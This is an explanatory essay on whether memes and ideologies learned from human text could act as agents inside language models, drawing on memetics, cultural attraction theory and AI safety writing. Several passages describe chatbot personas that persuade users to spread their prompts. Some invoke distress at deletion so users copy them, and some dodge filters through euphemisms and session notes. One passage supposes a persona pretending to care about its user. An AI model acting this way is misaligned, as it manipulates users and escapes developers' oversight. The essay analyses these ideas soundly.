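# Can self-propagating cultural patterns act as agents inside models trained on human text?

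## What the question asks: memes, agents and language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Along with grammar and facts, it learns religions, political doctrines, proverbs and slogans. Some of these have outlived their first believers by centuries, and people often talk about them as though they had aims, saying that a faith seeks converts or that a slogan refuses to die. The question is whether such a pattern, once a model has learned it, could act as an agent with ends of its own or is only a regularity that the model reproduces.

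This question draws on two older disputes. Since the 1970s, biologists, anthropologists and philosophers have argued over how ideas spread and whether anything like natural selection acts on them. Philosophers have also argued over what it takes for a thing to have goals. Borrowing a word from the first dispute can easily lead to an unjustified conclusion in the second, so the terms need care.

### Memes, replicators and ideologies

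The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* defines culture as any socially learned information, including beliefs, skills and languages. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed that this information comes in units, such as ideas, phrases or practices, that spread by imitation from one mind to another. He called these units memes.

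The New Year song "Auld Lang Syne" is an everyday example. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In notes he added in 1989, Dawkins guessed that the mistaken version spreads because the hiss of the "s" and the hard "k" carry across a noisy room, so a child who is unsure of the words picks it up without anyone having to prefer it. Dawkins treated this as a conjecture and suggested planting a similar mistake in "God Save the Queen" to see whether it would spread.

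Memes were meant to be a kind of replicator, like genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins later defined a replicator broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and called it active if it influences its own chances of being copied. The narrower sense is more useful here. In that sense, a replicator's copies resemble it because they derive from it, and its features affect how many copies there are. A joke pinned up beside an office photocopier is an example. Each sheet is copied from an earlier one, and more people copy a funnier joke, but the joke itself does nothing, since the staff and the machine do all the copying.

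Resemblance alone does not show that a meme has been copied. Suppose a guest tastes a Victoria sponge and bakes one at home the next day. The guest may have worked out the recipe from the taste, or may have already known one and simply remembered it. In the second case, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), the cakes are similar but no recipe was copied. Researchers have largely abandoned memetics, the attempt to build a science of culture on memes, partly because of such difficulties, though its vocabulary has survived.

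An ideology is bigger than a meme. The word is used neutrally here to mean a connected set of beliefs and values about how society is and how it should be. *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) describes an ideology as a network of values, attitudes, beliefs and reasons for those beliefs that a group shares. The paper gives the example of a supporter of police reform, who might value freedom, want to change how the police work, and believe that the criminal justice system disproportionately targets people of color. Their reason for that belief might be that Black people are less likely to get bail, which affects their sentences. The links between the parts matter as much as the parts, since a view on one point leads people to expect a view on another.

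Joseph and colleagues also distinguish the network from public statements. A post that reads "I support police reform" expresses a stance. That stance may reflect an ideology, but the writer's group identity and choice of emphasis also shaped it. The same caution applies even more to a language model, because its text is the first evidence available.

### Treating a thing as an agent

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. It involves treating a thing as having information and goals, then working out what it would be reasonable for it to do. Someone who knows nothing about mouse brains can still predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go towards the cheese. Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its moves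 by tracing the electric currents or following the program line by line, but the best machines were already too complex for even their designers to do this. It worked better to look for the best move and expect the machine to make it.

Dennett thought it misplaced to worry about whether the computer *really* had beliefs and desires. His definition doesn't imply that it does, and adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision. Similarly, someone may predict a church's growth very well by supposing that its creed "wants" converts, but this success doesn't establish what, if anything, the creed wants.

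A stricter criterion is needed, and William James gave one in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reprints. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever, because they have only one fixed response. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it. James's phrase for the difference was "the fixed end, the varying means". In this sense, a thing is goal-directed if it produces an outcome by changing its means when circumstances change.

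AI researchers sometimes require more than James's test does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) count something as an agent, roughly, if it prefers some futures to others, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They concede that there is no well-established definition. James's test is easier to pass because it doesn't require reasoning, and a pattern that failed it probably wouldn't meet their definition either.

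### How a model learns from text

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a recipe for computing with them. The weights start out random. In pre-training, developers run the model over books, articles, computer code and forum threads. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A model that captures what Methodists and Marxists tend to write next makes fewer errors, so training moves the weights in that direction without anyone writing Methodism or Marxism into them by hand.

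Predicting text well also requires some understanding of characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story where Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a model has learned to play in this way.

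After pre-training, a model will continue any text, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the weights again to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Researchers haven't settled how much post-training adds and how much it only draws out what the model learned in pre-training. This matters here because a creed that appears in an assistant's answers could come from either stage.

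### Where a pattern could sit

"The model has picked up an ideology" can mean several things, depending on where the ideology is supposed to be.

The pattern could be in the training text, outside the model, as sentences written by people and increasingly by other models. A model trained on descriptions of a behaviour can adopt it. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

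By then the pattern was in the weights. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, and every conversation uses the same ones, so whatever they encode persists until the developers train the model again. They mostly encode a disposition to produce certain text in certain circumstances, although models can also memorise passages word for word.

The activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular text, so they change from one conversation to the next. In a technique called steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues found internal features that correspond to sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, and injecting one of these into the activations made the Assistant behave accordingly. So a character trait can have a location and a causal role inside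 a model, but this is harder to establish for a whole ideology, with all its linked ideas.

The context is the text the model has before it as it writes: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. It can shape the model's behaviour to a surprising degree without any change to the weights. In 2021 Askell and colleagues got assistant-like behaviour by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the rogue machine in stories about AI takeover. The weights already held this trope, learned from human writing, and a few words of context were enough to elicit it. The model's subsequent reply to the user was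 benign.

Finally, many models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. These agents can save notes in memory files to read in their next session. The notes remain after the activations and context are gone, and other agents with access to the files can read them too.

Copying would mean something different in each of these places. A thousand people may ask the same model about a creed and get similar answers, none of which derives from another. A line of descent requires a model's output to become input again, as when somebody posts an answer online and it enters the training text of a later model, or when an agent reads a note, rewrites it and leaves the new version for its successor. Dawkins wrote in 1989 that computers would obviously come to host memes, but he was thinking of floppy-disk viruses, which computers copy exactly. A model that reads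 a doctrine and restates it copies it less exactly.

### Four claims

People who say that a cultural pattern is "alive" inside a model may have any of four things in mind.

1. The pattern recurs. It turns up repeatedly in what the model writes.
2. Copying and selection keep it going. Later instances derive from earlier ones, and some variants leave more descendants than others because of their features.
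3. The pattern forms one connected thing with causal force in the model, so that a change to it shifts the model's behaviour on many topics together.
4. The pattern pursues ends. It brings about some outcome, its own spread for instance, by varying the means.

Each claim attributes more to the pattern than the one before, but a later claim could be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a single round of training could put a tightly connected ideology in the weights without any selection, which would make the third claim true and the second false. The second claim also combines selection and replication, which theorists separate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection among tools requires only that tools vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds become more common because they suit local needs. Calling the tools replicators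 adds that they, or the ideas behind them, copy themselves much as genes do.

Selection does not give memes a purpose either. When biologists write that genes are "trying" to multiply, Dawkins explained, they mean that the genes whose effects we see tend to be those that behave in ways that increase their numbers. He thought the same shorthand might be convenient for memes and called the idea of purpose "only a metaphor" in both cases. For example, he thought it more likely that the threat of hell fire had lasted because it frightens people than that scheming priests had invented it, since he doubted that the priests were that clever.

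Suppose a model praises a certain creed whenever a user asks about it. The first claim is true of this model, possibly just because its training text held more praise of the creed than criticism, or because post-training rewarded agreeable answers. To support the second claim, one would have to show that some of the praise descends from earlier praise and that the wording affects which versions survive. To test the third, one would have to alter the model's internal representation of the creed and see whether its answers on marriage, money and punishment all change too.

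The fourth can be tested by blocking the creed's usual route, as a card placed over a magnet blocks iron filings. Users might stop asking about the creed, or the developer might forbid its name. If the model then stops praising the creed, it has behaved like the filings. But the creed might start to appear in answers about cooking, then in euphemisms once a filter caught its name, then in notes for the next session. If each new route opened as the last one closed, that would look like a fixed end with varying means. It would still be unclear whose end it was, because a model playing a devout missionary might do exactly the same.

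Some of the views below are theories of human culture, so applying them to the inside of a model is partly extrapolation. Writers who think cultural patterns are agents, and who call the most coordinated ones egregores, accept all four claims in some form, though some treat the fourth as only a useful description. Memeticists accept the first two and, if they follow Dawkins, take the fourth as a figure of speech. Cultural attraction theorists accept the first but doubt the second as a general explanation, because they think people mostly rebuild ideas instead of copying them. Dual inheritance theorists, who study how habits of learning shape what a population believes, accept the first and the part of the second about selection, without requiring exact copies. Those who attribute agency to simulated characters accept the first, accept the third for personas, and attribute any goals to the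 character rather than the creed. Those who see only statistics in a language model accept just the first claim.

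## The case that cultural patterns are agents

The case for calling cultural patterns agents rests on natural selection. Over many rounds of copying, the patterns that spread best crowd out the others, and the survivors come to look designed to spread. Anyone who wants to predict such a pattern can then ask what would help it spread, which means taking the intentional stance towards it. Dawkins, Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore developed this argument for human culture. Since 2020, a few AI safety writers have extended it to language models, sometimes without Dawkins's caution that the patterns' purposes are only metaphorical.

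### Design without a designer

Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, pointed out that natural selection doesn't require molecules or even life, so ideas could undergo it too. Selection would then favour the ideas that get copied most, whether or not they are good for the people who spread them. In an example Dennett took from Dawkins, an idea that gets its believers killed is at a disadvantage, but it can still spread if a well-publicised martyrdom inspires others to die for the same cause.

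Dawkins suggested that a custom might have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself", a possibility he thought biologists had overlooked when they asked how customs helped individuals or groups to survive. One of his examples was celibacy among priests. A gene for celibacy would normally disappear. But he supposed, for the sake of argument, that marriage takes up time a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock. Celibate priests would then do more to pass on their way of life to boys who had not yet chosen one, and the custom could persist even though it leaves the priests without children.

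Some ideas also seem to come with protection against whatever might eliminate them. A chain letter warns of what happened to people who broke the chain. When someone points out that a conspiracy theory lacks evidence, believers can reply that the conspirators are powerful enough to hide it. Dennett expected conspiracy theories to persist whether or not they were true, because they come with this answer to the usual objection. Such defences can arise without anyone planning them. If believers invent many theories and forget the ones that are easy to refute, those still in circulation will tend to have defences.

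In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) argued that a medium is hospitable to self-propagating patterns if it readily copies information accurately and readily carries out the instructions contained in it. Cells do both with DNA, and computers do both with programs. He thought brains did so less reliably but well enough. Children pick up a local accent so exactly that a New Yorker can tell a Bronx accent from a Brooklyn one, and most children follow their parents' religion, including its instructions to kneel or bow. He also expected ideas that support one another to spread together in "gangs", and counted Roman Catholicism as one such gang. Later writers call such a group a memeplex.

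In *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore argued that replicators are the ultimate beneficiaries of any evolutionary process, so an account of human behaviour has to consider what benefits memes as well as what benefits genes. She borrowed an example from Dennett, in which an early hominid bangs on a log for no particular reason and others copy the sound. Catchier rhythms spread at the expense of duller ones, and this can happen whether or not the drummers have more children. She extended the argument to the self, which she regarded as a memeplex, and called her own beliefs and opinions "survival tricks used by memes for their own perpetuation". She also speculated that programs posing as people in chat rooms might evolve to copy behaviour selectively from humans and from each other.

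The best support for using the intentional stance here comes from a parasite. The lancet fluke is a tiny worm that gets into an ant and drives it up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow both. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, pointed out that the fluke has no idea what it is doing. The ant still climbs for a reason, which is that climbing helps the fluke reproduce, not the ant. Dennett called this a free-floating rationale, a reason that explains a design even though nobody thought of it. He argued that a meme can evolve to do mindlessly whatever a fluke or a virus can. On this view, we can ask how a strange custom benefits a creed, just as a parasitologist asks how the ant's climb benefits the fluke.

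### From human minds to language models

A language model has both qualities that Dawkins looked for, since it can reproduce text closely and its developers train it to follow instructions. It can also play a character who argues, flatters and makes plans. *Agentic Language Model Memes*, a 2020 forum post, describes how these abilities might let a character spread. Somebody writes a prompt that leads a model to play a character with its own aims. The character persuades the user to share the prompt online. When a new model arrives, the character takes up a larger share of what that model is likely to produce. The prompts vary as people share them, and the more contagious versions become more common.

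The author hypothesized that this process would eventually produce prompts that spread well and also call up agents, whose copies might then coordinate to gain influence over people. The author was speculating about future systems, and suspected that GPT-3, the leading model of the time, was too limited, partly because it could take in only 2,048 word-pieces at once. Later models can take in far more, which removes that particular obstacle.

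Selection has to do much less in this version of the argument than in Dawkins's. The model can already imitate people who have goals, so selection does not have to build an agent out of slogans. Someone only has to stumble on a text that gets the model to imitate a suitable character, and others only have to pass the text on.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020) compares people to ships in the age of sail and memes to their crews. Whether a ship's crew are merchants or pirates is a better guide to where it will go than the size of its hold. If memes steered capable AI systems in the same way, a system might have no stable goal, because its goal would depend on the memes it held at the time, and those could change as it encountered others. Testing before release would also be less informative, because the system would later encounter memes that its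 developers had never tried on it.

Donald Hobson objected in the comments on the post that memes may have a large effect on people without having one on AI systems. Kokotajlo replied that he was only asking what would follow if they did. Daniel Filan added that memes need a population to spread in. A single powerful system surrounded only by simple software such as spreadsheets would have nothing to exchange memes with, but many similar systems might form such a population. Kokotajlo then described the case that worried him, in which the first few AI systems hold ordinary human ideas and appear perfectly well behaved, but different ideas flourish once there are many systems.

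In 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed an explanation, missing from both posts, of how a group of memes could amount to an agent. He treats memes as replicators and memeplexes as coalitions of replicators. In his account, some memeplexes come to coordinate their carriers so effectively that it becomes useful to describe the result as having beliefs and goals. He calls this result an egregore, an old occult term for a group mind. An egregore is related to its memeplex as an animal is to its genome. It usually runs across many minds at once, and part of it may run on a language model through the personas that the model can play.

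The comparison with an animal makes this a stronger position than Dawkins's. A mouse's genes have goals only in a manner of speaking, but the mouse has a brain, and it really does look for another way to the cheese when a cat blocks the first. An egregore would likewise have the use of its members' brains, and perhaps of a model's abilities. Kulveit thinks egregores can range from partners that benefit their hosts to parasites that only damage them, and an egregore that runs on both people and AI could be good for one and bad for the other. In the extreme case, which he calls possession, another process has taken over so much of an agent's thinking that it is more accurate to model the agent as a tool. He thinks this happens to members of some cults.

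### Persona or pattern

People who take this view disagree about which part of the system is the agent. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described chatbot personas that claimed to have awakened and whose users posted material online that helped produce more of them. Most cases began with ChatGPT 4o, but most other large models could sustain the behaviour once it had started. Lopez concluded that the persona is "the agentic entity here" and that the model is mainly what it runs on. When a reader asked whether a persona could really be trying to get into future training data, Lopez acknowledged room for doubt but was increasingly convinced that words such as "trying" and "hopes" were meaningful here.

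Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, considers the persona a symptom of the replicator, which is an underlying pattern of information that can exist in people and in models. A person who spreads the pattern is not the parasite, because the person is not what multiplies, and Douglas thinks the same is true of the persona. Douglas compares the pattern to a virus, because it has "no independent capacity to move or act".

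A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the pattern that produces it spreads aggressively and harms users, so judging a persona by talking to it could mislead people. Sincerity might even help the pattern spread. If a persona expresses distress at the prospect of deletion, and perhaps feels it, users may be more willing to copy it elsewhere. And if developers become good at detecting deceit, the patterns they miss will tend to be those with sincere personas.

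One reader of the post doubted this, arguing that a persona that knew it was part of a parasite could plan its spread and pretend to care about its user. Another noted that an AI could improve a message directly, without waiting for selection among random variants. Someone replied, conceding that both processes might operate but expecting much of the improvement to come from selection. People followed good traditions of food preparation for generations without knowing why they worked, and a single AI might likewise discover by reasoning only a small part of what trial and error can find.

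Another objection was that these systems do not evolve by natural selection, because training shapes a model's weights and computers then copy them without errors, leaving no variation for selection to act on. This is true of the weights, but the replicator Douglas has in mind is text that passes between users, websites and models, and people and models alter it along the way.

Lopez and Douglas can both be right, because Lopez is asking what acts and Douglas is asking what multiplies. But the difference matters for the claim that a pattern pursues its own spread. If Douglas is correct, the thing that multiplies can't act, so any acting is done by something else, which may have no interest in multiplying. Acting serves multiplying only in special cases, such as the character in the 2020 post who deliberately persuades people to share its prompt. Kulveit's scheme avoids this problem by treating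 the agent as something larger than either, but then one has to show that the larger thing exists.

### Does selection produce agents?

Selection has produced both agents, such as mice, and non-agents, such as burrs. A burr's hooks help it spread, but like James's iron filings, it has only one fixed response. The threat in a chain letter is more like a burr. It may be there because letters with threats outlasted letters without them, but it stays the same whether or not it works on a given reader.

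A population under selection can appear to vary its means to an end even when nothing in it is pursuing one. Suppose a website bans a slogan and a misspelled version soon becomes popular. Someone may have worked out how to evade the ban. Or people may have been misspelling the slogan all along, and the ban removed every version except theirs. The outcome is the same, but in the second case nothing pursued an end. Dawkins said that replicators have no foresight and can't be expected to give up a short-term advantage, even when doing so would benefit them later. So it would be better evidence of an agent if a pattern accepted a loss now for a later gain, or found a new route at the first attempt, with no failed variants before it.

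The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned against this sort of mistake in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He thought that people very readily explain events by hidden agents with agendas, and he grouped selfish genes and memes with stories of demonic possession. The warning is especially apt because Kulveit uses the word "possession".

Dennett would answer that he never claimed to have discovered hidden agents. When he called the meme the ultimate beneficiary of cultural evolution, he said that this was a point of view from which to compare explanations and "not to be heard as a bold empirical claim". That is a reasonable defence of the intentional stance, but it doesn't cover every claim that others have based on it. The claim that a cult member has become a tool, for example, is about that person, and it would be false if the member still weighed the cult's demands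 against other things and sometimes refused them.

Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, questioned whether memes have purposes of their own, even in the as-if sense. People's minds serve their genes' purposes and their own, and sometimes misfire. She saw no reason to think that the misfires would systematically produce memes with a third kind of purpose. Dennett replied with the example of the fluke, whose effect on the ant is more than a misfire. The example shows that a third kind of purpose is possible. But biologists can be confident about the fluke because its genes are copied with few errors, over enough generations for selection to build up a complicated trick. Ideas change much faster. If each retelling loses or alters parts of a pattern faster than selection can weed out the bad versions, complicated tricks can't accumulate, however contagious the simple ones may be.

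Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, set a further condition in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). It makes sense to treat an evolved thing as an agent only if its parts have a common purpose, so that its traits contribute to one overall goal instead of working against each other. An animal's genes mostly meet this condition because they reach the next generation by the same route. Dawkins noted that the expected route to the next generation is the only thing that separates an animal's own DNA from that of a virus. A virus can leave in a sneeze, but the animal's genes leave together in sperm or eggs, so whatever helps the animal to breed generally helps them all.

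Memes in a memeplex usually have no such common exit. People can learn a hymn without the theology, or keep a festival but drop the fasting. Even memes that do travel together may hinder each other's spread. Dennett gave the example of a magnificent march by Arthur Sullivan that would suit weddings and graduations if it didn't remind listeners of its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner".

Some institutions bind their ideas closely. A church that trains its clergy, fixes its creed and expels heretics makes it hard to pass on one doctrine without the rest. Kulveit restricts egregores to memeplexes with good coordination, which fits such cases. In a model, a saved file that describes a persona completely could have a similar effect, because whoever copies the file copies everything in it. The personas that Lopez described may be more loosely put together. One commenter on Lopez's post argued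 that the elements of the personas' spiral-themed belief system already existed in many places, and would recombine in another form if somebody removed it. The commenter meant this as a sign that the pattern is robust, but parts that separate and recombine so easily do not have much of a common purpose.

### Reasons, units and results

So far the argument has treated people mainly as a place where ideas compete. Many critics find this misleading, since people generally spread an idea because they believe it. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, accused Dawkins of playing down the role of truth and logic in the survival of theories. Dawkins had summed up the spread of religion as "Epidemiology, not evidence", arguing that a person's faith depends mostly on where they were born. He exempted science. Scientific ideas also compete, but he thought they spread as useful computer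 programs do, because people evaluate and recommend them. That exemption is hard to limit to science, since religious people evaluate ideas too, however badly Dawkins thought they did it.

Commenters on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had the same argument. One imagined an account of Christianity that treated it as an unusual kind of text, noted that infected people build large halls to read it aloud in, and never mentioned that Christians believe it to be true. The people who post on behalf of chatbot personas may likewise think they are helping a conscious being in trouble. Another commenter answered that the truth of such beliefs doesn't affect how they spread. Personas that claim to be conscious will spread better than those that don't, whether or not any of them is conscious. The first commenter agreed that truth might not matter but said that belief did, because predicting which text will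 spread requires understanding the psychology of the people who decide to share it.

The first commenter has the stronger argument. "Claims of consciousness spread well" is a useful prediction only because we know that people pity a being that seems to suffer. Once the explanation includes that pity, the planning and the goals belong to the people who act on it, and calling the text an agent explains nothing more. Dennett conceded something similar in 1990, when he wrote that the theory becomes interesting only where an idea's success doesn't match its merits. One of his examples is a tune that someone dislikes but hums all day.

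Memetics also had trouble establishing itself as a science. In the introduction to *Darwinizing Culture* (2000), a collection of essays for and against memetics, the anthropologist Robert Aunger asked its supporters either to prove that memes exist or to make successful predictions that no other theory makes. Blackmore replied in her chapter that the first demand was unnecessary. A meme is whatever people pass on when they imitate each other, and people do imitate each other, so memes exist. Memes also vary, and people meet far more of them than they can remember, so some are selected over others. This argument settles by definition whether memes exist, but it leaves open whether they are copied faithfully enough for selection to accumulate anything. Blackmore treated that as an empirical question when she discussed other kinds of social learning.

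Her main prediction was that the human brain grew to its present size because, once people began to imitate, the best imitators had an advantage. This can be tested in part, for example by scanning brains to see whether imitation needs as much processing as she supposed. Others have used computer models to show that genes for imitation could spread under her assumptions. But these results concern how the brain evolved, and they could all be correct without any meme being an agent.

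It is also unclear what counts as one meme. Dawkins counted anything distinctive enough for people to copy on its own, such as the phrase from Beethoven's Ninth that a radio station used as its call sign. If nearly everyone who holds one belief also holds another, he was willing to count the two as one meme. Biologists also accept some looseness in what counts as a gene. But if memes are defined by which ideas spread together, an observer can't use them to predict which ideas will spread together.

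Bruce Edmonds, who had helped to run the *Journal of Memetics*, concluded when it closed in 2005 that the analogy with genes had not helped people explain or predict anything they could not have explained or predicted without it. Most researchers gave up on memes, but *The 'thinking meme' meme* (Ritchie, 2021) names Dennett as a significant exception. Dennett thought the concept was useful even without a separate science of memes, just as biologists need the concept of a predator but have no science of predators. Physics explains why Einstein's equation is famous among physicists, but not why people who can't say what it means wear it on T-shirts. Dennett admitted, though, that the meme's point of view is of almost no use for understanding much of modern culture.

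Dawkins himself admitted he was "on shaky ground" about how faithfully people copy ideas, since nearly every scientist who passes on a theory changes it a little. He therefore defined the meme as the core that everyone who understands the theory has in common. But people might also arrive at the same core by working much of it out for themselves, as the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in Aunger's collection.

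## Cultural attraction theory: ideas are rebuilt, not copied

Stories and rules can stay recognisable for generations even when people don't copy them well, because each listener works them out again from partial evidence, and listeners with similar minds and knowledge tend to reach similar results. Sperber developed this view in *Explaining Culture* (1996), and researchers now call it cultural attraction theory. Memeticists had taken the stability of stories and rules as evidence that people copy them well. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber replied that they were offering as an explanation something that itself needed explaining.

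Sperber set three conditions for true replication. The original must help cause the new item, the new item must resemble it in the relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the person who catches it already knew how to laugh.

Sperber illustrated the difference with an imaginary experiment. Someone looks briefly at a meaningless squiggle and later draws it from memory. The next person does the same with that drawing, and so on down a line of people. Each drawing keeps some of the earlier mistakes and adds new ones, so a stranger could put the shuffled drawings roughly in order. Another line starts with a five-pointed star. If one person's star comes out lopsided, the next person still sees what it was meant to be and draws a proper one. A stranger couldn't put these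 drawings in order, because the mistakes don't build up. The stars are alike mainly because everyone in the line knows what a star looks like. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips actually ran the experiment.

Dawkins answered such cases by arguing that a child who learns to fold a paper boat copies the instructions and not the particular creases, so sloppy folds aren't passed on. Sperber objected that nobody can see an instruction. A child who watches a demonstration sees only moving hands, and the child has to use existing knowledge to infer what the person folding is trying to do. This inference, rather than copying, removes the errors.

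Most learning combines copying and reconstruction. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) points out that a child learning the word "dog" can more or less imitate the sound but can't imitate the meaning. When someone says "what a nice dog!" in front of a terrier, the child has to work out that the word covers other dogs but not cats. The balance also depends on what the learner wants. A child learning to tie her shoes does best to follow the demonstration closely, whereas an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start.

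If many people rebuild an idea in the same direction, their versions gather around a particular form, which attraction theorists call an attractor. When a child learns the word "red", her colour vision pulls her towards a particular shade rather than the average of everything she has heard called red. Other people's vision pulls them towards nearly the same shade. Colour vision does less to fix the meanings of "crimson" and "indigo", which vary more from person to person. The physical world can have a similar effect. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can't learn to build dry stone walls by imitation and instruction alone, because each stone presents a new problem. Gravity and the shapes of the stones help to keep the technique stable.

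### Counting what each item leads to

Models of selection usually give each variant a rate of reproduction. Claidière and colleagues wanted to include cases where one variant leads to another, so they sketched a device called an evolutionary causal matrix. It is a table with a row and a column for every type of item. The entry in row X and column Y, written I_XY, is the average number of Ys at the next time step that result from each X now. To predict the number of Ys, multiply the current number of each type by its entry in column Y, then add the results:

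N_Y(t+1) = Σ_X N_X(t) × I_XY

Dividing by the total for all types gives Y's share of the population.

One of their examples is an imaginary English-speaking community that has borrowed the Latin word "data". Some people say "dar-ta" and others say "day-ta".

| | Leads to "dar-ta" | Leads to "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation leads to five more utterances of its own kind, so neither has an advantage in reproducing itself. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", because "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better, while people who hear "day-ta" rarely say "dar-ta". Even if only one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta" at first, the community settles at 86% "day-ta" after forty steps. "Dar-ta" leads to more utterances in total, nine compared with 5.1, but four of the nine are "day-ta".

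The entries on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, show how much items lead to more of their own type. If all the other entries are close to zero, the matrix describes ordinary selection with a little mutation. Claidière and colleagues therefore regard selection as a special case of attraction.

The diagonal can also be empty, as in their example of a folktale. Memories of the tale lead to tellings, which lead to new memories. They suppose that each memory leads to six tellings and that a listener needs to hear the tale five times to remember it properly, so each telling counts for a fifth of a new memory. Six times a fifth is 1.2, so the number of memories grows by 20% with each round. The tale spreads even though no memory directly produces another and each new one combines several tellings, unlike a gene passing from parent to offspring.

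### Two ways to become common

The matrix makes it possible to compare rebuilding and selection in their pure forms. Suppose a saying has two versions, A and B, and each occurrence leads to exactly one later occurrence. People who hear A repeat it as B with probability 0.1, and people who hear B repeat it as A with probability 0.3. If A's share of the population is *a*, its share in the next generation is:

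0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.6*a*

This equals *a* when *a* is 0.75. At that point, 7.5 of every hundred occurrences change from A to B and 7.5 change from B to A. The share of A approaches 75% from any starting point, and its distance from 75% shrinks by 40% in each generation. Selection plays no part, because A and B leave equal numbers of successors.

In a second population, people copy both versions exactly, but each A leaves 1.1 successors and each B leaves 1, so the ratio of A to B grows by 10% each generation. If A starts at 1%, the ratio is 1 to 99, and A reaches half the population when 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, after about 48 generations. Another 48 bring A to 99%, and it continues towards 100%.

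| Generation | Rebuilding, A starts at 1% | Rebuilding, A starts at 99% | Copying, A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 31% | 89% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 69% | 77% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% | 2.6% |
| 48 | 75% | 75% | 49.5% |
| 96 | 75% | 75% | 99% |

B remains at a quarter of the first population because people keep turning A into B. A memeticist might say that A has an advantage even there, since 90% of A's successors are A while only 70% of B's are B. But if only those two figures mattered, B would die out.

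The fact that A became common doesn't show whether rebuilding or selection was responsible. A population where A started above 75% would help, because rebuilding would then make A rarer and selection would make it more common. But copying with occasional errors can also leave A settled below 100%, so the best evidence is a record of which occurrence led to which. In the rebuilding population, 30% of B's successors are A, and a few dozen cases would be enough to notice this. The difference between an average of 1.1 successors and an average of 1 is much harder to detect. If the numbers vary at random around those averages, it would probably take more than a thousand occurrences of each version.

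Experimenters can rule out this kind of selection by having each person pass the saying to just one other person. If chains that begin with B often turn into A, people are rebuilding. Experimenters can also have a demonstrator add signals that suit only the demonstrator's own situation and aren't meant to be learned. A learner who copies should reproduce the signals, while one who rebuilds the action should tend to drop them. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* reports that a trial of this method separated the predictions of the two accounts.

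### Does an attractor explain anything?

The word "attractor" sounds like the name of a cause, and some critics have found the theory circular. One complained that calling a custom an attractor "simply repeats the fact" that people pass it on often and without much change.

Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, conceded that an attractor explains nothing by itself. They compared it to life expectancy or a centre of gravity, which are useful in descriptions but don't cause anything. People tell many versions of "Little Red Riding Hood", and the attractor is the type around which those versions cluster. The explanation has to come from what they call factors of attraction, the causes that bias people's changes in one direction, and researchers need separate evidence for each factor. Similarly, "survival of the fittest" explains nothing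 until biologists identify what made a particular animal fit.

The best example for cultural attraction theory is a study of portraits. Researchers already knew that a direct gaze holds people's attention. If that preference affects what artists paint and what the public likes, portraits should gradually shift towards sitters who look at the viewer, once no convention prevents it. The study found this trend in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty, though direct gaze had only a slight advantage. Proponents of the theory also suggest that opposition to genetically modified food may persist because the technology conflicts with people's intuitive ideas about living things. This is weaker evidence, because they devised the explanation after seeing the opposition.

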